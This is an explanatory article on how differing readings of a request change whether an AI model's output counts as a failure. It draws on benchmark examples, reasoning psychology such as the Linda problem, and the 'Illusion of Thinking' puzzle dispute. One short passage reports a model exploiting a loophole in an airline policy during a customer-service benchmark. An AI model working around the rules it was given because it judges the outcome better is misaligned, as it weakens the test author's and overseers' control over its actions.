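# Disagreements over what task an AI model was asked to do, and how they change verdicts of failure

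## What a failure verdict depends on

A failure verdict is a judgement that an AI model did not do what someone asked of it. Most of the models concerned are large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that take a written request and produce a reply or, with access to software tools, a series of actions. Two people can agree on every fact about a request and its output and still reach opposite verdicts, because they disagree about what the request asked for. Scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test requests with a method for marking the replies) are based on such verdicts. People also judge failure informally, as when a chatbot muddles a list or a coding assistant changes the wrong file. They often go on to infer from a wrong answer that models lack some ability, or from an unwelcome action that the model had a bad motive.

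### The parts of a verdict

The *request* is the question or instruction the model received, along with any accompanying material. A *reading* is one interpretation of what the model was asked to do. The *intended task* is what the person who made the request wanted done, which the wording may not convey. The *output* is whatever the model produced. A *standard* determines which outputs count as right under a given reading, and a *grader* applies that standard. The grader may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a written rubric, or a human or machine judge.

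A published result usually shows the request, the output and the mark, so readers have to infer how the request was interpreted and what standard the output was held to. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how the request and the standard can fail to match on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks. If the request is for a script and doesn't specify a file path, but the tests check for the script at one particular path, an agent can write a working script and still fail.

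A model can fail many test items because the request doesn't state a standard that the checker applies. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about preferences, a response had to make the right kind of move and also contain particular content, such as a sufficiently specific question. The checker accepted 50.79% of the responses from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although the model had mostly chosen the right kind of move. When the request spelled out the required content and the core acceptance checks stayed the same, the checker accepted 94.40%.

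At least five parties can have a reading of the task, and their readings may differ. The asker knows what they wanted but may not notice what they left out. A benchmark often has no asker in the ordinary sense, only an author who wrote both the request and the answer key, which records that author's reading. The model's developer also has a reading, since it decides in training how the model should treat vague requests. A critic usually forms a reading later, with access to the transcript and a reason to care about the result. The model is the fifth party, at least in the sense that its output fits some readings better than others.

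In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) describe a chain in which a sender expresses an intended task in a message, the receiving model reconstructs a task from that message, and the model then acts on its reconstruction. They measured reconstruction and action separately by putting 6,629 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). In one run, the model had to pick the description that matched what the question asked for from a short list. In another, it answered the question. In 56.4% of the question-model pairs, the model picked the right description but answered wrongly. In 1.4%, it picked a wrong description but its answer still passed. These made up 32% of all the pairs in which the model misread the question.

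On identical messages, the rate of misreading ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron. Much of Nemotron's higher rate came from how it handled the last option on the list, but when the intended task was listed first or second, the highest rate among the models was still 3.8 times the lowest. The 32% comes from comparing two separate runs, so a model that picked the wrong description in one may have read the task correctly when it answered in the other. Either way, whether an output was marked right or wrong is poor evidence of which reading produced it.

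A model may also be unable to produce a reading that the request plainly allows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The paper distinguishes all the valid answers to a question from those a given model can produce. Larger models covered more of the valid answers, but even the strongest one tested fell well short of covering them all. An evaluator who sees only "Scarlett Johansson" cannot tell whether the model chose the 2016 film or could not produce an answer for the 1967 one.

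### A small formal model

Let *q* be the request and *c* its circumstances: who is asking, for what purpose, and which conventions apply. *T*(*q*, *c*) is the set of reasonable readings of *q* in *c*. For an output *o* and a reading *t*, *V*(*o*, *t*) is 1 if *o* passes under *t* and 0 if it does not. *V* represents the standard, and a grader is someone's attempt to compute it.

Researchers who work on ambiguous questions use similar schemes. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, pair each interpretation of a question with its own answer, and count a question as ambiguous only if distinct interpretations lead to different answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) implements *V* as instructions for a judge model, which receives an answer and one specific interpretation and scores the answer from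 0 to 10 on that interpretation. A pass or fail verdict is enough to define two kinds of failure.

- An output is a **robust failure** if *V*(*o*, *t*) = 0 for every *t* in *T*(*q*, *c*).
- An output is a **contested failure** if *V*(*o*, *t*) = 0 for at least one *t* in *T*(*q*, *c*) and *V*(*o*, *t*) = 1 for at least one other.

Suppose someone types "sort these names alphabetically" and supplies Ada Young, Ben Moss and Zoe Adams. This could reasonably mean sorting by first name or by surname.

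| Output | First-name reading | Surname reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Young, Ben Moss, Zoe Adams | pass | fail | contested failure |
| Zoe Adams, Ben Moss, Ada Young | fail | pass | contested failure |
| Ben Moss, Ada Young, Zoe Adams | fail | fail | robust failure |

Three names can be listed in six orders. Four of them, including the scrambled one in the table, are wrong whether the asker wanted the names sorted by first name or by surname. The surname order happens to be the first-name order reversed, so a critic who is thinking only of first names will see a correct surname list as exactly backwards and may conclude that the model sorts in the wrong direction.

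How plausible each reading is depends on the circumstances. The list is already in order by first name, so sorting it that way would change nothing. This favours sorting by surname, though not decisively, since people do ask for a list to be put in order without checking it first. Surnames look likelier still if the names are for a school register, but not if they are for place cards at a children's party.

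The disagreement disappears when both readings give the same list, as they do for Ada Adams, Ben Moss and Zoe Young. The words are still ambiguous, but no output can pass under one reading and fail under the other. A test made up only of such lists would never show which reading a model had adopted.

The verdict depends heavily on which readings *T* includes. Adding a reading can turn a robust failure or a clear success into a contested case, but never the reverse, so someone defending an output has an interest in a broad *T*. Some readings, however, are too implausible to include. "Sort these names alphabetically" could just about mean sorting the letters inside each name, which turns Ada Young into "Aad Gnouy", but hardly any competent reader of English would take it that way.

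The intended task can lie outside *T*. For example, the asker may have needed names written as "Adams, Zoe" because a spreadsheet requires that format, but never mentioned the spreadsheet. A correctly ordered list with names written as "Zoe Adams" then does not meet the asker's need, even though it passes under every reading the request could reasonably support. The missing file path on Terminal-Bench is a similar case.

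### When the model replies with a question

The model might instead reply, "By first name or by surname?" That output contains no list, so *V*, applied literally, gives it 0 under both readings, the same as the scrambled order. Few people would accept this verdict. The obvious fix is to treat the whole exchange as the output, judge the final list, and account separately for the burden of asking.

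*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation along these lines. A simulated user has a fixed set of preferences and reveals one when the model asks about it or when an attempted answer violates it. Otherwise, the user tells the model to use its best judgement. The researchers count incorrect assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions, and they penalise irrelevant questions more heavily late in the conversation, when less remains uncertain. If the user wants a list sorted by surname, asking "By first name or by surname?" uses a turn but is not penalised. Asking about capital letters counts as an irrelevant question, and sorting the list by first name counts as an incorrect assumption.

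Whether asking clarifying questions helped depended on the task. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with no special guidance made 0.81 incorrect assumptions per conversation and took 1.90 turns. When it was instructed to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, incorrect assumptions fell to 0.28, but conversations lengthened to 4.20 turns, repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and final accuracy fell from 63.47% to 59.80%. The same instruction worked better on requests for charts, where incorrect assumptions fell from 1.16 to 0.73, conversations lengthened by only about half a turn, and accuracy barely changed. The user in these tests was scripted and always answered to the point. Real users may be less patient, or may not know what they want until they see a list.

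The content of a clarifying question also matters. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists several ways of handling ambiguity badly. An agent may silently assume that "clean up" means deleting rows with missing values. It may ask for "more details" without saying which, or invent a constraint, such as the data already being in order. "Could you tell me more about these names?" is phrased as a clarifying question but would not be useful. A reply can also both ask and answer, so the judging scheme in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) records asking, answering and refusing as separate properties. That paper's main finding is that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

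Saparina and Lapata propose an alternative that needs no second turn, a reply that gives a labeled answer for each interpretation. For the three names, that means two short lists. A person can easily pick the right one, so the reply plausibly passes under both readings, but a program that expects exactly three lines would fail to process it. The verdict also depends on whether anybody is there to answer a clarifying question. On a benchmark that allows only one reply, even an excellent question gets no credit.

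### Three disputes that look alike

People who disagree about whether a model failed may be disagreeing about which readings belong in *T*, which reading in *T* should determine the verdict, or whether the output passes under a reading that everyone accepts. They often argue about all three at once, even though different evidence bears on each.

Usage and convention help show which readings of a request are reasonable. One can ask how competent people with no stake in the result understand it. Anthropic's guide says that a good task is one on which two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. Disagreement suggests that *T* has more than one member or that the standard is vague. Agreement is weaker evidence of a single, clear reading than it looks, because experts share habits. Two librarians would probably both sort by surname and might never notice that they had a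 choice.

People can agree that two readings of a request are reasonable and still disagree about which should decide the verdict. There are clear reasons to use the asker's intention, but also to use the most natural reading of the words, particularly when the asker has published them as a test and other people rely on the score. Surveys of how people read the request cannot settle this alone, because the disagreement is partly about whose reading ought to count. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The model failed the evaluation as written, but by Anthropic's account it found the customer a better solution. Whether that was a failure depends on whether the model should be judged by the test author's understanding of the policy or by the customer's interest.

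Once the parties agree on a reading, they only have to check the output against it. If both want surname order, they check whether the list runs Adams, Moss, Young. A mistake in an answer key is also a matter of checking, provided that the key's author and the critic agree on what the question asks. Only arguments over which readings are reasonable and which one governs concern the task. Checking early whether the output passes under any reasonable reading saves time, because if it fails under all of them, nobody has to decide between the readings in *T*.

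### Ambiguous tasks and ambiguous inputs

A task can be clear even when the material it applies to is ambiguous. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which a nurse hands a doctor "her phone". If the model is asked whom "her" refers to, the task is clear, but the sentence lacks the information needed to carry it out. *T* has one member, and any dispute concerns *V*: whether to accept "the nurse", or only an answer that the sentence does not make clear whom "her" refers to.

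Their own experiments concern the other kind of ambiguity. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, so a label on it could refer to either. Participants saw two sentences, one labelled X and the other Y, and had to label a third. When the instruction didn't name the category the labels tracked, they mostly scored about 50%, as guessing would. When it did, they scored perfectly on all but one of the six tasks. But when the labels tracked negation, people scored 100% even with no category named, perhaps because a "not" stands out to human readers. An evaluator can thus find a task obvious because of what people tend to notice, even though the request itself may do little to convey it.

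With this kind of ambiguity, a model can score low because the grader accepts only one reading. In an experiment in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), a model saw examples that mapped [2,5] to 2 and [4,3] to 4. Both "pick the first number" and "pick the even number" fit. The researchers counted only the even number as correct, and accuracy was 0%. With examples that ruled out the first-number rule, accuracy was 94%. Measurements inside the model showed that the ambiguous examples weakened the signals for the even-number task and activated those for the first-number task. The 0% is best understood as a set of contested failures, since the model could pick the even number when the examples made that task clear.

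It is sometimes hard to distinguish an ambiguous task from a clear task with a missing fact. Saparina and Lapata discuss the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The database queries for the two readings differ only by a pair of brackets, but this is task ambiguity because it is unclear what to retrieve. In contrast, "sort by surname" is a clear task even when the list includes a Maria Garcia Lopez and nobody knows where her surname begins. A rough test is whether a clarification would change what the model has to do or supply a fact it needs to do it.

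Tamkin and colleagues also point out that a request may fit arbitrarily many tasks, so nobody should expect to write *T* out in full. Dutta and colleagues handle this by listing only the details a user cares about and accepting any reasonable assumption about the rest. For example, a user usually doesn't care whether the sorted names appear on one line or three.

### Meeting a specification and having the right one

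Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models, because a program can meet its written requirements and still be useless to the people who ordered it. They call checking a program against its written requirements verification, and checking it against users' needs validation. NASA's *Product Validation*, part of the agency's systems engineering handbook, gives the usual slogans: verification shows that "the product was done right", and validation that "the right product was done". It advises that a system that passes verification but fails validation may need a redesign or a negotiation with the customer.

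In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a system's function as what the system is intended to do, and treat the specification as a description of that function. A failure occurs when the service departs from the function, because the service does not comply with the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the function. They conclude that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only after seeing its consequences.

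Suppose a school wants names sorted by surname, but the specification for its sorting program requires comparing names from the first letter onwards. The program prints Ada Young, Ben Moss, Zoe Adams. It passes verification because this order matches the specification, but it fails validation because the school wanted surname order. On the 2004 definition, this is a failure even though the code contains no error. Under that definition, failure in effect depends on the program's intended function, whatever the specification requires. The definition does not specify whose intention determines the function. This is a large omission for a general-purpose model, because the developer intends a broadly helpful assistant, the person asking intends a sorted list, and a benchmark author intends a measurement.

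Avižienis and colleagues also describe "inconsistent failures", in which users perceive the incorrect service differently and some may perceive correct service. Contested failures are only partly similar. Engineers usually worry about a component that sends conflicting information to different users, whereas in a contested failure people see the same output but judge it by different standards.

Requests to language models fit this framework awkwardly. An engineering project has a specification that several people have reviewed, and NASA recommends frequent conversations with users while the design can still change. Someone who asks a chatbot to sort three names writes a one-line specification and expects the model to fill in the rest. The distinction between a failure and its cause carries over more easily. Avižienis and colleagues use the word *fault* for the cause people assign to an error,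 and they count omissions and unwarranted assumptions in a specification as faults. In their terms, someone who wanted the names sorted by surname but got them sorted by first name has experienced a failure, and whether the fault lies in the request or in the model is a separate judgement.

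## Telling a misreading from a missing ability

When a model gives a wrong answer, one observer may conclude that it lacks an ability, while another replies that it competently did a different task. Psychologists had the same argument about people's answers for decades before language models existed. From the 1970s onwards, experimenters gave people short problems in logic, probability and choice, and most participants gave answers that broke the textbook rules. Some researchers concluded that human thinking is systematically irrational, but others thought the experimenters had misjudged their participants.

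### Four explanations of a wrong answer

Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, set out four explanations for apparent reasoning errors that leave the participants largely rational. A participant may have made a performance error, a passing lapse of attention or memory. The problem may demand more computation than the person can manage. The experimenter may have judged the answer by the wrong standard, for instance by applying a theorem that does not fit the case. Or the participant may have interpreted the task differently and given a good answer to another question.

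Asking the same question again helps identify lapses. A lapse is random, so it should not recur in the same form, whereas someone who misread the question or could not hold all its parts in mind will probably go wrong in the same way next time. Lapses on one task should also be unrelated to lapses on another, but Stanovich and West found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 between scores on different reasoning tasks and concluded that lapses explained little. An evaluator can run the same request on a model many times. An error that appears in nearly every run is not a lapse, but it could come from a misreading or from a limit on what the model can compute.

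The explanation that a subject understood the task differently is the easiest to abuse, because an inventive defender can find some question to which almost any answer is right. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman joked that such defenders recognised only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Howard Margolis, another participant in the debate, accepted that people usually give a sensible answer to some question, but pointed out that this question can be wildly different from anything the words could mean. Misreading a question that badly is itself an error. A model that often misreads plain requests also lacks an ability, though it may not be the one the test was meant to measure.

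### The Linda problem

The best-known case is a problem that Amos Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". About 85% ranked the longer statement above the shorter one. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

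Suppose there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and, if she is one, a 90% chance that she is active in the movement. The chance that she is both is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%, which is less than 5%. However, someone who sees the two statements in the same list may take the shorter one to mean that Linda is a bank teller who is *not* active in the movement. The chance of that is 0.5%, so under this reading the popular choice to rank the longer statement as more likely is correct.

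Tversky and Kahneman tested this possibility by rewording the shorter statement so that it applied "whether or not" Linda was a feminist campaigner. The error rate fell from 85% to 57%. The unintended reading may explain some of the errors, but more than half of participants still made the error when the wording ruled that reading out.

Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer raised another objection in 1999, arguing that many participants take "probable" in an everyday sense, closer to "plausible" than to its mathematical meaning. A Linda who works in a bank and campaigns for women's rights fits the description better than one who only works in a bank, so the popular ranking is reasonable if the question is about fit. Adding "whether or not" does not exclude this reading, because participants still have to rank the statements by how probable they are.

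An experimenter can avoid the word "probable" by asking for numbers. For example, of 100 women who fit Linda's description, how many are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers active in the feminist movement? Fewer people commit the fallacy when asked this way, a result Stanovich and West replicated. But counting also makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. Someone who understood "probable" mathematically and still got the ranking wrong may now get it right, so the improvement is not a measure of how many people had misread the word.

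### Tests based on ability and explanation

Stanovich and West gave the Linda problem to 150 people and compared their answers with their scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. The 121 who committed the fallacy scored 82 points lower on average than the 29 who avoided it. If the textbook answer rested on a bad norm or a perverse reading of the problem, one would not expect more able people to favour it.

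The same comparison of ability scores can also count against a textbook answer. In one problem, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it always detects the disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Participants had to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive result has the disease. Among 1,000 people there would be about 1 true positive and 50 false ones, so the textbook answer is about 2%. Yet participants who answered above 90% had higher ability scores than those who answered below 10%. Stanovich and West took such patterns as a possible sign that the standard norm does not suit the problem. They also considered that participants who gave the low answers may have reached a small number without doing anything like the proper calculation.

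A correlation with ability cannot settle whether the less able participants misread the question or reasoned badly about it. People who do well in admissions tests have practised reading questions as examiners intend. Stanovich and West suggested that fast, automatic thinking leads people to interpret a problem in its conversational context, while slower thinking lets them set the context aside. If so, the two groups may well have answered different questions, and the gap in scores shows which question the more able group answered. Similarly, if stronger models agree with an answer key more often than weaker ones, this is some evidence for the key's reading, but the stronger models may also have seen more tests of the same kind.

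The other test is to explain the reasoning behind the textbook answer and see whether people adopt that answer. Paul Slovic and Tversky did this in 1974 with a choice problem from the economist Maurice Allais, in which many people's choices violate an axiom of utility theory. They presented arguments for and against the axiom. Participants found the arguments against it at least as convincing, and did not tend to switch to the textbook choice. This suggests that they had understood the problem and rejected the axiom. Stanovich and West also found no strong shift towards the textbook answer to the disease problem after they explained it.

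The result is harder to interpret when people do change their answers. They learn from an explanation both how the experimenter understood the question and how to work out the answer, so it could correct a misreading or a mistake in reasoning. Some people may also defer to whoever is explaining. Presenting both sides, as Slovic and Tversky did, helps reduce this deference. With a model, an evaluator can also argue just as confidently for a wrong answer. If the model adopts that answer too, its switch to the right one is little evidence of what it had originally understood.

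### "The Illusion of Thinking"

All four explanations reappeared in a widely reported dispute about AI in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study published that June, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. These models write out long working before they answer.

In Tower of Hanoi, *n* disks start in order of size on one of three pegs and have to end up on another. Only the top disk of a stack can move, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line have to swap sides using one empty space. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks to match a target.

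The length of the shortest Tower of Hanoi solution grows quickly with the number of disks. To move *n* disks, a solver has to move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the other *n* − 1 back on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves, *M*(*n*), is therefore 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1. Since *M*(1) = 1, *M*(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, and fifteen need 32,767.

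The researchers analysed 25 replies per model at each puzzle size. A program checked every move and marked the whole reply wrong if any move was wrong. On Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models failed much sooner on other puzzles. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

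As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving the models a solution algorithm did not improve accuracy on Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise, and that they carried out exact steps poorly. The algorithm result is stronger for Hanoi, where the pseudocode determines every move. The pseudocode for Checker Jumping tries moves in turn and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search.

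### Long lists and unsolvable crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued in reply the same month that most of the collapse came from the design of the experiments. One complaint was that models sometimes cut long answers short. In a replication of the Hanoi test, a model wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". An automatic checker marks this reply as a failure, even if the model could have produced the remaining moves.

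Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and the Claude and DeepSeek models in the Apple study could produce at most 64,000 of them in a reply. Lawsen estimated that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Approximate tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

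By this estimate, a complete list for 13 or more disks would not fit within 64,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that this limit does not explain the failures at eight disks. He attributed those to models stopping early even when they have room to continue.

The request told the model to include "the complete list of moves" in its final answer, so a reply that stops partway fails under any reasonable reading of the instruction. But it is weak evidence that the model could not have continued. Lawsen objects here to the inference that the researchers drew from the failure, so the reply can still count as a failure.

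Another, less clear part of the request told models to include the complete list of moves for any potential solution they explored in their thinking. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment took this to mean that models had to rewrite the list at every step, which would make the output grow with the square of the number of moves. Commenters pointed out that models did not do this in practice. Lawsen corrected the calculation and called the instruction's intent ambiguous.

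Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper, which leaves out Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their best evidence against the length explanation is how early the lists went wrong. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that only stops early leaves a correct but unfinished list, so a wrong move at step 40 needs another explanation.

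They also checked whether the failures were due to chance, since models normally choose each token partly at random, which could cause occasional slips in a long list. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks with the randomness turned off, but with it on, the model still solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Random slips are therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

The River Crossing objection was more damaging. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original experiment included such cases and counted every reply as a failure. Even a model that correctly declared the puzzle impossible would have failed, so these failures don't measure the models' abilities. The revised paper keeps only the cases with fewer than six pairs. It maintains that its main finding survives, because most models already failed with three pairs.

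Lawsen found a subtler mismatch in Blocks World. The researchers originally requested the *minimum* sequence of moves, but their checker accepted any valid sequence. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instruction would have attempted a harder task than the one the researchers scored. The request printed in the revised paper is only for "the sequence of moves".

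To show that the models could solve large Hanoi puzzles, Lawsen asked several of them for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The programs are good evidence that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry it out, because a computer running the program would generate the 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues also argue that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so writing one reveals little about step-by-step reasoning.

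### Knowing the method and carrying it out

A model can know the method and still fail at move 40 if it makes small errors along the way. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, its chance of producing a perfect list for *n* disks is 0.99 raised to the power 2^*n* − 1, which is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.6% for nine. Accuracy falls sharply even though the error rate per move never changes, so a sharp drop is poor evidence that a model's reasoning breaks down at a particular size. But a constant error rate does not fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which suggests that its error rate per move rose with the size of the puzzle.

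Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether shorter outputs would help. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. It still struggled with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and had problems with as few as four disks. The pair usually avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

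The same researchers reran River Crossing using only solvable cases. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easier than it sounds because two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, over and over, without any actor leaving their agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings. With a boat for three, the pairs have to split up, and the solver has to search for a safe order. The original test included cases that nobody could solve, but this model also had difficulty with some of the solvable ones.

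*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) is another retest designed around these objections. It used only Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution for any number of disks, and stopped at eight disks. It allowed 30,000 tokens per solution, far more than the list of moves needs.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, separated execution from planning by putting the best strategy in the request. In one version of their test, the model saw only the current position and had to give the next move and the position it led to. On Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got each step wrong at most 8% of the time. In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini failed more than half the time on a few steps once there were 12 or more checkers on each side. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 on each side.

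A misreading of the whole task can't easily explain these errors, because the same instructions worked for nearly all the other steps. Majority voting did not fix them, because when a model usually gets a step wrong, the wrong answer usually wins the vote. Different models mostly failed on different steps. But the way the researchers divided up the work mattered. When o4-mini could predict several moves ahead at difficult points, it solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers on each side, compared with 11 when it handled each step separately.

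By 2026, models had improved on these puzzles but still failed at larger sizes when they worked without tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle. All six solved the two easiest levels of Tower of Hanoi, but at the fourth level accuracy collapsed for every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Across all the puzzles, GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. The Apple team used a single accuracy score, but this paper's marking scheme separates finished answers that break the rules from replies with no complete, readable solution, which makes it easier to tell whether a model made a mistake or stopped short.

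Utsho and colleagues argue that if a model is reasoning algorithmically, its performance should decline gradually as puzzles grow, while an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. Their own formula for compounding errors undermines this argument, because it predicts a steep fall even when a model carries out every step equally well.

Other tests show progress on parts of the problem. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on Blocks World tasks. The length of 3.0 Pro's working grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas the models in the Apple study cut theirs back on hard puzzles. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model could carry out in one reply. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These results show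 that models differ widely in their ability to execute long sequences, although the steps were not Hanoi moves.

Comparing the same models with and without tools can help rule out a misreading. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 on a different task, whose depth the researchers could increase. At a depth of 127, each model got 3 of 100 answers right without tools. With tools, Sol got all 50 right and Opus got 49 of 50. If the models had misunderstood the task, they should have failed with tools too. They probably understood what to compute but could not reliably do that much computation without tools.

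### Giving people the same request

Claims that models lack an ability often assume that people would do better. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who defended the Apple study, conceded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that many people also make mistakes on eight-disk Hanoi, but said that this is why we invented computers. That is a fair point about what we want from machines, but it does not provide a human baseline. A baseline would require people to attempt the same task under the same conditions, typing 255 moves as lists of numbers with no disks to handle and no chance to correct a mistake.

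Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) ran a comparison of this kind in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* Earlier researchers had found that models did about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with sensible ones, and doubted that models use instructions as people do. But they had assumed without testing that people would do badly when the instructions made no sense.

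Webson and colleagues collected 597 responses from online workers and gave the models the same items. Each item contained two sentences, and the underlying task was to judge whether the first supported the second. Sensible instructions asked for that judgement. Irrelevant instructions put an unrelated remark between the sentences, such as a warning about boiling bonito flakes for too long. Misleading instructions asked a different question, such as whether the two sentences meant the same thing. The researchers chose items where the misleading question and the underlying task had opposite answers, so they could tell from each response which task the person or model had done. Participants saw one test item before anything else, so they could not learn the task from earlier examples.

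The researchers scored every response by the underlying task, regardless of the instructions. People's median accuracy was 78% with sensible instructions and 76% with irrelevant ones. Without a usable instruction, people apparently fell back on the same default task as the models. With misleading instructions, their score dropped to 27% because they mostly followed the instructions as written. GPT-4 scored 30% there, while Flan-T5, an older model, scored 80% because it often did the default task anyway. Judging whether one sentence supports another may be an unusually natural default, and these are 2023 models, so the result is now more useful as a warning about human baselines than as a description of current models.

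In the misleading condition, a low score was a sign of following instructions, so ranking by accuracy alone would have put Flan-T5 above the people. If the researchers had relied on intuition about the irrelevant condition, they would have mistaken ordinary human behaviour for a defect specific to models. A fair human baseline therefore needs the same wording and marking rule, and people should get no explanation or practice that the model did not have. If many people give an answer that the key marks wrong, the key's reading is probably not the only reasonable one, though a model may have given the same answer for a different reason.

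### The clarification test

A clarification test rewords a request to exclude one reading, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the behaviour changes. Tversky and Kahneman's use of "whether or not" was an early example. An evaluator could add "by surname" to the request to sort names. If a model that had sorted by first name now puts Zoe Adams first, it was already able to sort by surname. The experiment on picking the even number from a pair used the same approach, but excluded the other rule with new examples instead of new wording.

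The main weakness of rewording a request is that the new wording may give away the answer as well as rule out a reading. Adding "by surname" to a sorting request still leaves the model to do all the sorting. But if someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, adding that the car has to be there leaves almost nothing to work out. The version of the Linda problem that asks for numbers falls in between, because it removes the ambiguous word but also makes the relation between the two groups easier to see.

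Passing a reworded request is little evidence that the model misread the original if the new wording gives too much away. Suppose the only explanations for an error are that the model misread the original request or that it lacks the ability. Let *m* be the chance that it passes the reworded request if it misread the original, and *g* the chance that it passes if it lacks the ability. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of a misreading by *m*/*g*. If *m* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.1, the odds rise ninefold. If the new wording gives so much away that *g* is 0.8, they rise by a factor of only about 1.1.

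Evaluators can estimate how much a rewording gives away by trying it on weaker models that are known to lack the ability. They can also test the hint and the clarification separately. In the Linda problem, one group might see a reminder that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, with "probable" left in place, while another sees a definition of "probable" without the reminder. If the reminder alone produces most of the improvement, misreading the word was probably not the main problem. Evaluators can also ask explicitly for the supposed misreading. A model that sorted by first name should give its original list again when the request says "by first name".

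When a rewording makes no difference, the model may lack the ability, or it may have a third reading that the new words do not exclude. Hertwig and Gigerenzer raise this kind of objection when they argue that "whether or not" leaves the meaning of "probable" open. Still, the remaining errors are evidence that the excluded reading is not the full explanation, and a hint in the new wording cannot account for them.

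Some changes that look like clarifications actually replace the task. Lawsen's request for a program is an example, because the original request clearly asked for a list of moves. Success on the new request helps show which part of the work the model can do, but it does not show that the model misread the original request.

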